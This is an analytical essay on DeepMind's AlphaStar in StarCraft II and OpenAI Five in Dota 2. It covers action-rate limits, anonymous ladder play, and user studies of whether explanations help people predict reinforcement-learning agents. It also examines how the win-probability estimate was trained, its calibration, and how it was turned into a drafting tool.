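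The camera can't be the whole explanation, though. The agent's army turned around every time the Warp Prism appeared, so the agent evidently noticed the raids but failed to find a response that would stop them. TLO remarked that the agents he had seen so far often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, which suggests that the problem existed before the camera was introduced. The 94% figure doesn't show that more training would have helped, because it comes from games among agents. If no agent in the league made this kind of raid, the prototype couldn't have learned about it from another week of training. The same doubt applies to DeepMind's estimate that a camera agent was almost as strong as one with the full view, since that rested on an internal leaderboard. Silver said that he couldn't tell which explanation was right.

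### Strategy or speed

Players divide StarCraft skill into macro, which means running the economy and choosing what to build, and micro, which means controlling units in battle. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa through better decisions in both, rather than through faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. Its agents averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation. The December agents could see all their visible units at once, but they still shifted their activity between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals.

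Many viewers had just watched AlphaStar's Stalkers defeat MaNa's Immortals and didn't believe DeepMind's comparison of AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) with the players'. On 29 January, five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to its post, explaining that TLO's APM was inflated because he used rapid-fire keys and a key binding that repeatedly removed units from groups and added them back. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which leaves out redundant actions, were sometimes higher than either player's.

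An average also doesn't show when the actions happen. Korzekwa went through the second game against MaNa in five-second steps and found that the agent averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270 and peaked at 495 to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. The agent reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions moved a unit, chose a target or used an ability at the right moment.

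To measure how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 tournament replays featuring players known for their speed. They often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 while fighting. After excluding repeated clicks and orders to the economy, he couldn't confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. In the games against MaNa, he found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds of fighting, and six on which it passed 500. He concluded that the difference was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. His method was rough, because he judged by eye what counted as combat, he isn't an expert player, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. These errors could make the figures less accurate, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

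The limits DeepMind had set allowed such bursts. Irpan gives them as 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. A rate of 600 a minute for five seconds comes to

$$600 \times \frac{5}{60} = 50 \text{ actions,}$$

and nothing stopped an agent from using most of them within a single second. The game's own counter also scores some commands as more than one action. Together these two facts help to explain how viewers saw the display jump to 900 and even 1,500 APM, although the agent was obeying its limits.

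According to Vinyals, DeepMind based the limits on human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II. But much of a fast player's APM is wasted, so a program limited to the same total can take many more useful actions than the person. Korzekwa tested this by playing against the game's built-in opponent. Pointless clicking raised his APM from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

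The critic Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose argument Boing Boing summarised, suspected that imitation was to blame. He thought AlphaStar had picked up useless clicking from human replays and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to raise the limits to leave room for useful actions, and the agents then used the extra actions in battle. Vinyals confirmed that the agents clicked needlessly because they had imitated people, and that early agents trained with a very low limit didn't control individual units in battle at all. But Pietikäinen was guessing that DeepMind chose its limits for this reason.

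AlphaStar had an advantage in precision as well as speed. A person has to move a mouse to each unit and loses accuracy when hurrying, while AlphaStar specified the unit and target directly and never misclicked. It could also respond much faster than its average delay suggests when the network set a short wait before its next observation. Silver put that wait at about 250 milliseconds on average, with computation and communication making up the rest of the delay.

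DeepMind's count of attention shifts doesn't remove the objection to the zoomed-out view either. A human player who moves the camera away from a battle stops seeing it, but a December agent that turned to another part of the map still received the position and health of every visible unit in the battle. This must have made it easier to direct three groups of Stalkers at once.

Irpan still thought the critics were giving AlphaStar too little credit. Older StarCraft programs used thousands of actions per minute and were nowhere near professional level, so speed alone doesn't win games. He also pointed out that good micro includes rapid judgements about when to attack or retreat, which depend on the enemy's army, its position and what may be hidden nearby. But when MaNa was asked what had won the games, he said that mechanics had, and that few crucial decisions had come up.

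The two sides were partly arguing over a distinction between strategy and execution that training doesn't make. An agent learns whichever strategy wins most often with the abilities it has. Answering Immortals with a mass of Stalkers is a bad decision for a human player, but it may be a very good one for an agent that can save almost every damaged Stalker. A slower agent would have learned to build something else. The December games show that AlphaStar chose armies it could use well, but not how good those choices would have been if it had controlled its units only as well as a human can. Irpan proposed tightening the limits to see whether the agent found other ways to win.

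### Playing in secret

DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar, but it changed so much else at the same time that the result isn't a clean test. In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, Battle.net's public ranking system. It played under anonymous accounts and only against people who had opted in. Scientific American reported that DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before these games.

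The new limit of 22 actions in five seconds was less than half the earlier 50, if DeepMind counted them in the same way. Camera movements now used up part of the allowance. One action could include selecting units, giving a command and choosing a target, so DeepMind noted that it might count as up to three on the game's own display. Figures from Vinyals and colleagues show the effect (in the APM columns, AlphaStar comes first and the human players second):

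| Race | AlphaStar's rating | Average APM | APM exceeded 0.1% of the time | Highest APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 205 / 234 | 537 / 907 | 621 / 1,814 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 200 / 260 | 554 / 789 | 755 / 890 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 259 / 317 | 823 / 1,663 | 1,192 / 4,199 |

The Zerg agent probably reached 1,192 APM because identical repeated commands didn't count toward the limit, and Zerg players often order many units of one type at once. Korzekwa's observation is more informative than the table, which compares all of AlphaStar's actions with all of a human's, including useless clicks. In the suspected AlphaStar replays that players had posted by September, he saw peaks of no more than 380 APM, and those occurred outside combat.

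AlphaStar could still select any set of units, wherever they were, and target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person could. It also received details that people have to work out or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again. Vinyals and colleagues believed that it made little use of its extra freedom to select and target, because it had learned to play from people.

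Players soon worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. The best clue was that its replays showed no control groups, which are sets of units that a player can select with a single key. Nearly all high-level players depend on them, but AlphaStar picked its units directly from a list. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch streamer, became suspicious of an opponent who flew workers into his base to fight and lifted buildings off the ground when the game was clearly lost. After winning, Lowko checked the replay and found that his opponent had used no control groups.

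DeepMind tested a version of AlphaStar from the middle of training anonymously, but players identified it after 50 games. The company stopped that test while the agent's rating was still rising and spread the final version's games over several accounts. Secrecy gave DeepMind a fair estimate of how strong AlphaStar was against people playing their normal game. But as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the test did not directly measure how the agent would do against opponents who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. Players in OpenAI's Arena had been free to do that, so AlphaStar's 29 losses are less useful for learning how to beat it than OpenAI Five's 42.

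All three agents reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region. The Protoss agent's rating was close to TLO's, which was 6,336 when DeepMind used his recent games to check its calculations. This fits Korzekwa's earlier estimate, based on leaked games, that AlphaStar was beating most Grandmasters but wouldn't be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. It also gives context for the first December result, because TLO played those games as Protoss, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reports that he put himself in the top 1% with that race but not at a professional level.

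### What the ladder replays showed

The replays that players posted during the summer contained mistakes that strong players almost never make. Korzekwa mentions agents that walled themselves into their own base, crowded their army into a narrow passage to reach one well-placed enemy, and stuck with a tactic that wasn't working. He thought these mistakes resembled the weakness that MaNa had exploited in January. They are the best evidence that undertraining wasn't the only reason the prototype lost to MaNa, because the summer agents had used the camera throughout their training.

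DeepMind released the full set of replays in October, and viewers came to similar conclusions. They admired a powerful Zerg attack from three bases and the agents' sense of when to fight. They also found that AlphaStar struggled against air forces and in long games, and one viewer watched it fall for the same kind of trap several times in a single game. Viewers picked the games that interested them, so their impressions are weak evidence of how often such things happened.

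One small habit shows how hard it is to infer an agent's purpose from its behavior. Nobody can build on the destructible plates near some bases, and human players often destroy them early to avoid clicking on one by accident during a battle. AlphaStar destroyed them too, although it couldn't misclick. A viewer suggested that it had copied the habit from human replays and kept it because it never made it lose a game. Brockman had reasoned similarly about the odd habits of OpenAI's one-on-one bot. Without the human replays for comparison, someone might have thought AlphaStar destroyed the plates as part of a plan.

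The professionals DeepMind quoted were positive about the final version. TLO praised its sense of when to engage and said its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. When he attacked in several places at once, it didn't always catch everything, which he found more human. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited it with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". MaNa enjoyed the games but could still spot weaknesses. All three had helped DeepMind, and TLO was an author of the paper, so they were knowledgeable insiders whose criticisms carry more weight than their praise. Kelazhur's view that the strategies were original conflicts with that of viewers who saw mainly copied human play. Neither side counted how much of the play was copied, though the released replays and public human games would make that possible.

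### The league's charts

DeepMind also published charts that summarise far more games than anyone could watch. One chart from January shows how the proportions of Stalkers, Zealots, Adepts, Disruptors and other units built by the league's strongest mixture of agents changed over 14 days of training. According to DeepMind, risky early attacks with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar were popular at first, but later agents dropped them for approaches such as building extra workers or sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy. Irpan warned against reading much into the large share of Stalkers and Zealots, since these are the first fighting units a Protoss player can build and every army needs some for defence.

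An animated chart traces the training of one of the agents that played MaNa. Each dot represents a member of the league. Its position shows that member's strategy, and its size shows how often the agent faced that member in training. Viewers can see the agent's own dot move as its strategy changes and which opponents it was facing at the time. This comes closer to explaining the agent's strategy than a count of units does. If the strategy changes soon after a certain opponent becomes common, that opponent may have caused the change. But DeepMind was also adjusting learning objectives during training, and viewers can't separate the two influences using the chart.

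For the October version, Vinyals and colleagues charted the average number of each unit that the league's Protoss agents built over 44 days. The exploiters tried out new combinations of units quickly, while the main agents did not. The authors take the changing mix as a sign of diverse strategic progress. It does show that the league kept trying different armies, but several features of the charts limit what anyone can learn about strategy:

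- The October chart divides every count by that of the most common unit. Suppose an agent builds 20 Stalkers and 10 Zealots, so that Zealots stand at 0.5. If it later builds 40 Stalkers and still 10 Zealots, their value falls to 0.25, although it makes just as many as before.
- An average can hide two strategies. An agent that builds only Stalkers in half its games and only Zealots in the other half looks the same as one that always mixes them.
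- The January chart describes a mixture of agents whose weights changed over time. Its colours can shift because a new agent has replaced an old one, even if no agent has changed the way it plays.
- The October chart leaves out workers to make it easier to read, so it can't show whether the main agents still had the habit that players had noticed first.

The counts also don't record when a unit appeared, where it went or what the opponent was doing, so they can't explain why early rushes declined. DeepMind's data show that the newest agents had the most weight in the league's strongest mixture, which means they did well against the older ones. They may have learned to scout for a rush and stop it, or they may have been fast enough in battle to survive one without seeing it coming, and the chart would look the same either way.

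## Experiments on how people understand strategy-game agents

Players and commentators explained OpenAI Five and AlphaStar with some confidence, but nobody measured how often their explanations were right. Researchers have studied more generally whether people who watch a strategy agent come to understand it correctly. The studies described here used recordings of human professionals, small agents trained for the experiment, or simpler games. None tested OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, so the findings apply to those two systems only by analogy.

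### Students watching a replay

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues gave 20 students a 16-minute StarCraft II replay and asked them to make sense of an AI player's decisions. All the students had played StarCraft for at least ten hours, and none studied computer science. They worked in pairs so that they would think aloud, and they could pause, rewind and click on anything. They also wrote down every event they considered critical to the outcome.

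The researchers couldn't find a program that played well enough, so they showed students a tournament game between two human professionals and labelled one of them an AI. Most students believed it. One said the player "must have been programmed to spam", gaming slang for repeating the same action. Another noticed that the player sometimes behaved like a person but, instead of doubting the label, suggested that the AI was trying to act like one.

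The students rarely asked why the player did something. About half of their why questions came when they saw something unexpected or did not see something they expected. Two pairs who said the play was standard asked no why questions. Not asking why when play looks standard is risky with an agent like AlphaStar, which learned from human games, because a move that looks normal may not have the normal reason.

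The students also missed events that they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed new bases among the critical decisions, but only one pair noted all eight new bases in the game's log. The researchers attributed nine of the omissions to distraction, and in eight of these the students were watching units that were fighting or seemed about to fight. Some pairs missed a base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at. The students also almost stopped noting scouting once the fighting started, although both players kept doing it.

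Finding information in the replay took the students a lot of effort. The pairs spent an average of 34 minutes on it, and the slowest took 61. One pair moved around the screen seven times to learn whether a player was building anything new, which a menu would have shown in two clicks. Rewinding gave the students more information but also more to remember. Pairs who rarely rewound finished sooner but ignored much of the game.

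### What professional commentators explain

Experts might do better than students. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied how 16 professional commentators, working in pairs, explained ten tournament games between human players. The researchers sorted 1,024 of the explanations by the questions they answered. One explanation could answer several questions, so the commentators' column adds up to more than 100%.

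| Question | Students' questions (202) | Commentators' explanations (1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or has happened? | 148 (73%) | 595 (58%) |
| What could happen? | 16 (8%) | 376 (37%) |
| How should one play? | 9 (4%) | 233 (23%) |
| How good was that action? | 8 (4%) | 112 (11%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 (7%) | 27 (3%) |
| Why didn't the player do something? | 7 (3%) | 6 (1%) |

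Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the students' 202 questions, so the first column mostly describes four people. The commentators were much more consistent with one another.

Dodge and colleagues suggest two reasons why commentators rarely said why a player made a decision. A knowledgeable audience may not need an explanation when players do what it expects. Explaining also takes time, because a commentator has to connect an earlier event to a current decision while the game continues. One pair of commentators did this when they explained that a player who had seen enemy aircraft would invest in air defences. More often, commentators described a move and its possible consequences, or stated a general rule, such as that a player facing a certain threat needs more troops. A rule like this explains why a sensible person would make the move, but a trained network may make it for some other reason.

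The commentators could see the whole map but still missed events. One pair was following a battle when a second one broke out elsewhere and destroyed a player's third base, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened. Commentators could also switch the display to show only what one player could see. They did this 36 times, 29 of them to judge a player's scouting. A similar switch would not have revealed that OpenAI Five couldn't detect the Fissure wall, because fog of war wasn't the cause.

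Both studies show what observers look for and what they miss. Neither compared the explanations with the players' actual reasons, so the results don't show how many explanations were correct.

### A controlled test of explanations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do. They trained an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft II, which they described with four actions and nine variables, and recorded it playing against the game's built-in opponent. They divided 120 people recruited online into four groups of 30. One group only watched the game. Another was also told which variable each action was likely to increase. The third received short causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones.

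The causal explanations came from a graph that the researchers drew by hand. Its arrows show which variables affect which others when the agent takes a given action. During training, a program learned an equation for each arrow. For example, $F_{S,A_s}(W)$ estimates the number of supply depots $S$ from the number of workers $W$ when the agent takes the action $A_s$, building a depot. When someone asks why the agent built a depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the beginning and end of the chain. When someone asks why it did not build barracks instead, the program computes the conditions that would have favored barracks and reports how they differ from the actual ones. In the researchers' example, the agent had one depot and would have needed three for barracks to be the better choice. The explanation was that more depots would serve the agent's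 goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

After watching five clips and asking questions about them, each participant saw eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. The group given short causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.53 for the group given none, a statistically significant difference. A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so watching alone had taught people very little. When the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", the two averages corresponded to about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. The group given detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than the group given none.

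People given the short causal explanations became better at predicting the agent, but they did not report significantly better understanding than people given none. The groups also did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of trust. With 30 people in a group, the experiment could have missed small differences.

The graph describes how actions change the game, not how the network chooses between them. Even so, a program that used only the learned equations predicted the StarCraft agent's action about 95% of the time. An account of an agent can therefore predict its actions very well without describing its internal computation. Such a graph is also much easier to draw for nine variables than for the 16,000 values that OpenAI Five received at each step.

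### Summarising strategy automatically

A program could go through the recordings to find what people overlook. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) built one, described in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, and tried it on small StarCraft II battles in which the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. The agent can attack the centre directly or first capture other buildings to get reinforcements.

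The program translates each recording into 51 features that people can read, such as "the enemy has defenders near its command centre". It then groups games with similar patterns of action and searches each group for statements linking a condition, an action and a goal. To find out which statements say something distinctive, it compares the agent with one that acts at random. If a statement holds in a share $p$ of the agent's games and a share $q$ of the random agent's, and $p$ is at least as large as $q$, its score is

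$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

In one group of games, the agent's units got close to the command centre every time. The random agent's units did so in half of its games, so this behaviour scores only about 0.7. The agent also acquired aircraft in every game of that group, while the random agent did so in about 5% of its games, which gives a score of about 3.

To validate the method, the researchers wrote an agent with six rules and checked whether the summaries recovered them. They largely did. In one group of games, the program found that the agent got aircraft and attacked the command centre with them while its ground troops stood still, as the rules prescribed. But the researchers had chosen the features partly with those rules in mind, which made the test easier.

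The researchers had no such answer key for their trained agent, so they could only compare the summaries with what they saw in the replays. The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of games, compared with 52% for the rule-based agent. In many games, the trained agent's troops wandered around the middle of the map. The program found no statement to describe this, and the researchers took it as a sign of indecision. But the program would also have found no statement if the troops had a purpose that the 51 features couldn't express.

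Sequeira and colleagues did not test whether the summaries help people. A related paper, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), also reports no user study of its new measures.

Because the method needs only recorded play, someone could adapt it to AlphaStar's published replays. They would have to replace the random agent, preferably with human games, because a player acting at random in a full game of StarCraft II would hardly build an army, and almost everything AlphaStar did would look distinctive by comparison.

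### Whether a convincing explanation improves prediction

Researchers often judge explanations by asking people how well they understood them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions and don't show whether an explanation is useful. *CausalXRL* (2026) still reports high ratings for understanding and reliability as evidence that its causal explanations work.

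Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with 100 people and the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game position with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and had to pick its goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

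| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The result for the reward summaries came mainly from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they read descriptions of the next action, they were less accurate the more confident they felt.

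Seeing more of the agent's behaviour helped people more than any other explanation, which supports watching replays. But people still got almost half of the answers wrong in a simple game, even with the right answer in front of them. Spectators had a much harder task when they tried to work out whether OpenAI Five attacked towers to earn points or to win the game.

People may notice their mistakes about an agent more easily when they can choose what to watch. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), one group searched an agent's recorded behaviour with their own queries, and another watched highlights picked by a program. Several people who searched became less confident in their theory after seeing something that contradicted it. The highlight viewers lost confidence because they found nothing useful in the videos, and most found it hard to check their ideas.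 The first group had only eight people, and the second had five.

Other recent experiments did find that explanations improve prediction. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) approximated an agent's behaviour with a decision tree and had a language model put the relevant branch into words. Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for prediction as ones written by a human expert. But participants had trouble spotting facts that a language model had made up. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations that covered how the tasks of agents in a team depended on one another led participants to make more correct predictions and give higher ratings.

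Good explanations can help people predict an agent, and people sometimes like those explanations too. But a convincing explanation doesn't in itself show that it will help people predict the agent. Towers and colleagues found no link between how well people felt they understood the agent and how accurate they were, and Madumal and colleagues found better prediction without a clear gain in felt understanding.

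A person may correctly predict an agent's next action but misunderstand its purpose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that heads east, either to clear rubble or to explore a new room. The problem is worse in Dota 2, where OpenAI Five chose an action more than seven times a second. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest asking people to predict an agent's next sub-goal, though they know of no objective way to establish the true sub-goal. Dota 2 replays partly solve this because they show which building a team attacked next. An experimenter could stop a replay of OpenAI Five half a minute before an attack, ask people to name the building, and test whether those who had received an explanation predict it more accurately.

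## Win-probability estimates and what they leave out

OpenAI Five estimated its team's chance of winning at every step of every game. These forecasts are easier to check than explanations of an agent's play, which people can seldom confirm or refute. OpenAI added the estimate as a network output in late June 2018 because the developers wanted to see what the network was predicting. During matches, the program posted some of the estimates in the game's chat, where opponents and spectators could read them.

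### How OpenAI trained the estimate

A small network attached to the main one estimates the win probability. At every step, it turns the LSTM's output into a number between 0 and 1. The training target is 1 if the team goes on to win and 0 if it loses. If the agent wins 70 of 100 games that pass through positions the network can't tell apart, an estimate of 0.7 gives the smallest average error, so training pushes the estimate toward the actual share of wins.

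The training program didn't wait for games to finish, however. It collected them in segments of about 34 seconds, and only the last segment of a game contains the result. Berner and colleagues filled the gap with the network's own estimates. If a segment ends at time $t_2$, every step in it gets the label

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the last segment of a game the team wins} \\ 0 & \text{in the last segment of a game it loses} \\ \hat{y}(t_2) & \text{in any earlier segment} \end{cases}$$

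where $\hat{y}(t_2)$ is the estimate at the end of the segment.

Take a very short game of three segments, which the agent wins. The untrained network gives 0.50 throughout. Assume that the estimate at the end of one segment is also the estimate for the next, that each round of training moves every estimate a fifth of the way toward its label, and that the same game comes up again each time. The labels then develop like this:

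| Round | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1 |

After the first round, the estimate for segment 3 has risen to 0.60, which becomes the label for segment 2. The win doesn't affect the estimate for segment 1 until the third round. A real 45-minute game has about 80 segments, so the result takes many more rounds to reach the earliest ones. The agent also loses some games that look like this one, so the labels for segment 3 are a mixture of 1s and 0s, and the estimates stay below 1.

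*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) points out that the win-probability estimate doesn't discount the future. A win 40 minutes away counts as much as one in the next minute. The value estimate covers more than winning, so it can be high when the heroes are about to collect a lot of gold, even if they will probably lose the game.

OpenAI trained several other predictors on the same LSTM output, including ones for attacks on buildings, and blocked them from changing the main network. The win-probability output did send a learning signal back into the LSTM, with a very small weight, for what Berner and colleagues call historical reasons. If a predictor can recover a fact from a network it did not help train, the network must have learned that fact for other purposes. That inference is slightly weaker for win probability, because this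 output may have helped put some of the information about winning into the hidden state. The effect was probably small, since the value estimate was already training the same LSTM to predict rewards, including the reward for winning.

The policy did not use the win-probability estimate to choose actions, and Berner and colleagues list the estimate among the parts that were unnecessary for play or training. OpenAI Five might still play differently when the estimate was low, for example by avoiding fights, because the policy and the estimate drew on the same hidden state. But overwriting the estimate alone would not change the agent's behaviour.

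### Three forecasts in August 2018

OpenAI showed the estimates to the public on 5 August 2018, in the match against the team of commentators and former professionals. VentureBeat reported that the program posted its forecast in the chat at the start of each game. OpenAI Five and its opponents chose the heroes for the first two games. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for OpenAI Five.

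| Game | Forecast at the start | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won | 21 min 37 s |
| 2 | 76.2% | Won | 24 min 53 s |
| 3 | 2.9% | Lost | 35 min 47 s |

The first forecast surprised observers, who thought the line-ups were about even. In the third game, OpenAI Five played well enough to raise the estimate to 17% at one point, but it lost.

All three games went the way the forecasts leaned, which looks impressive but says little about whether the percentages were right. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. If OpenAI Five's three forecasts were exactly right, the chance of getting these three results was

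$$0.95 \times 0.762 \times 0.971 \approx 0.70.$$

A much more cautious forecaster who gave 70%, 70% and 30% would have given these results a probability of 0.34. The results therefore favour OpenAI Five's forecasts over the cautious ones by only about two to one. They favour a reckless forecaster even more, because forecasts of 99%, 99% and 1% would have given them a probability of 0.97.

A proper test would require counting the wins across many games with similar forecasts. Even 20 games with a forecast of 95% wouldn't settle whether the forecast was accurate, because an agent whose true chance was 85% would still lose no more than one of them about 18% of the time. OpenAI could easily have run such a test by having copies of the agent play thousands of games with the same line-ups. Berner and colleagues write that their method trained the predictors "to a degree of calibration and accuracy",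 but they give no figures. The chat messages can't replace those figures. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), an account of the later match against OG, describes messages that appeared when the estimate passed a threshold, so they are a selected sample. Players may also play worse after reading that they are almost certain to lose.

OpenAI Five's win-probability estimate depended heavily on the choice of heroes, ranging from 2.9% to 95% before anyone had moved. If those numbers were accurate for self-play, hero choice alone could almost settle a game between two copies of OpenAI Five.

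Even if the estimate had been calibrated in self-play, it would not have been reliable against people. In training, the opponent was nearly always the agent itself or a recent version of it, so the estimate is roughly the chance of beating an equally strong opponent that plays the same way. Before any heroes were picked, the final agent gave Radiant, the team in the lower-left corner of the map, a 53% or 54% chance of winning, yet the agent won about 99% of its games in the public Arena. In January 2019, it played the professional team SG Esports twice with both sides using the same heroes, so neither had an advantage from the line-up. SG Esports surrendered both games in under 28 minutes.

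The 95% forecast and the observers who saw an even match could therefore both have been right. The observers were judging the line-ups by how people play those heroes, while the forecast was based on how OpenAI Five plays them. The quick win doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI Five also won the second game quickly, when its forecast was much lower.

### How the estimate became a drafting tool

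Before a normal game of Dota 2, the teams draft heroes by taking turns to pick them. Players consider drafting very difficult, because how useful a hero is depends on the other nine. OpenAI Five never practised it, since the training program gave both teams random heroes. But the developers realised that its win-probability estimate at the very start of a game was a rating of the line-ups, because hardly anything else differs between games at that point.

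In the summer of 2018, OpenAI took a week to turn this into a drafting program. The developers made an artificial opening observation for each of the 11 million possible pairings of teams from the 18 heroes then available, and recorded the network's estimate for each one. By the time of the match against OG, the pool had shrunk to 17, because a game update had greatly changed one of the heroes. One team can then choose any 5 of 17 heroes and the other any 5 of the remaining 12, which gives

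$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896$$

pairings.

A table of complete line-ups doesn't directly show which hero to pick first, because the opponents will respond. The program therefore used minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will always make the reply that hurts most. Let $V(d)$ be the worth of an unfinished draft $d$ to OpenAI Five, and let $d+h$ be the same draft after someone adds hero $h$. Then

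$$V(d) = \begin{cases} \max_h V(d+h) & \text{if OpenAI Five picks next} \\ \min_h V(d+h) & \text{if the opponents pick next} \end{cases}$$

When all ten heroes are in place, $V$ is simply the network's estimate. The program starts with the complete drafts and works backwards.

Suppose OpenAI Five has one pick left and the opponents then make the last one. If it takes hero A, its chance of winning is 70% or 45%, depending on which of two replies the opponents choose. If it takes hero B, its chance is 60% or 55%. The program assumes the opponents will choose their best reply, so it picks B, which gives it a 55% chance compared with 45% for A. Hero A would be better against opponents who replied badly.

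The program could pick instantly because OpenAI had calculated everything beforehand. The Game Haus reports that developer Brooke Chan laughed when the broadcast's host asked why the program seemed to think between picks. OpenAI had added the pauses so that the human players wouldn't feel rushed.

### The draft against OG

The win probability shown during a minimax draft is calculated on the assumption that both sides will make their best picks. It therefore stays the same when OpenAI Five picks and when the opponents make the pick the program rates best for them. Any other pick by the opponents can raise it but not lower it.

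In the first game against OG, for example, OpenAI Five played as Radiant and OG picked first. OpenAI Five's win-probability estimate was 52.8% before any picks and rose to 65.1% after OG's first. OpenAI Five then made the two picks it rated best. OG's second and third picks raised the estimate further, and their last two left it unchanged. The Game Haus gives slightly different figures from the broadcast, 64.3% after the first pick and 67.6% after the draft.

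OG's first pick was Earthshaker, the hero who casts Fissure. Berner and colleagues note that the network rated Earthshaker low, contrary to what players generally think, and attribute this to OpenAI Five's trouble with the geometry of the spell. A Fissure wall is useful only where it blocks an enemy's escape or splits a team. OpenAI Five controlled every Earthshaker in training and didn't get much out of the hero, so the network correctly learned that teams with Earthshaker lost those games more often.

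OG did not have the same trouble with Fissure. The 12-point jump measures how much picking Earthshaker would have hurt OG if OpenAI Five had been playing their side too. The pick might have hurt a professional who places Fissure's wall well much less, or not at all. It could even have been good, because OpenAI Five had also had trouble with enemy Fissures in August 2018. OG's loss in that game doesn't show that Earthshaker was a mistake, since they lost the second game as well.

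The drafting program thus rated every hero from OpenAI Five's experience of playing it. This suited its own picks, but a person would be playing the enemy heroes, so the program could overestimate or underestimate how dangerous they were. Heroes who depend on fast reactions, for example, may be more dangerous when the agent plays them than when a person does. Berner and colleagues mention a similar case in the OG draft, where OG's fourth pick was Riki, a hero whom people and OpenAI Five play very differently. The estimated win probability didn't change after the pick, which means the program had rated Riki as the best choice available to OG, but that rating was based on OpenAI Five's way of playing Riki rather than OG's.

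In other respects, the ratings agreed with those of human players. The network rated Sniper, a long-range hero, highly and gave Radiant a small advantage, as players traditionally do. This agreement suggests that the network had learned something about the game itself as well as about its own way of playing. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the ratings of all 17 heroes next to their win rates among human players.

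### One game, many versions of the network

The estimate also responded to events during play. Berner and colleagues plotted it for the whole first game against OG and marked two moments. About five minutes in, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the estimate fell sharply. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes in the middle lane, and the estimate reached 95%.

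The second moment puzzled viewers. OG were slightly ahead on kills and had just killed a hero and destroyed a tower. According to The Game Haus, their players asked in the chat for a new win percentage, to the commentators' delight. Less than a minute later, after winning a fight, OpenAI Five announced that its chance of winning was above 95%. Within two more minutes, it had destroyed two more towers and both barracks in the middle lane.

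The estimate was evidently based on more than kills. It might have depended on how long OG's dead heroes would be gone, where the others were standing, or how much health the buildings had left, all of which the network received as input. An expert might have noticed the same things with a little more time. Neither paper compares the estimate with a simple formula, such as one using each team's gold and remaining towers, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much better it was than an ordinary reading of the scoreboard.

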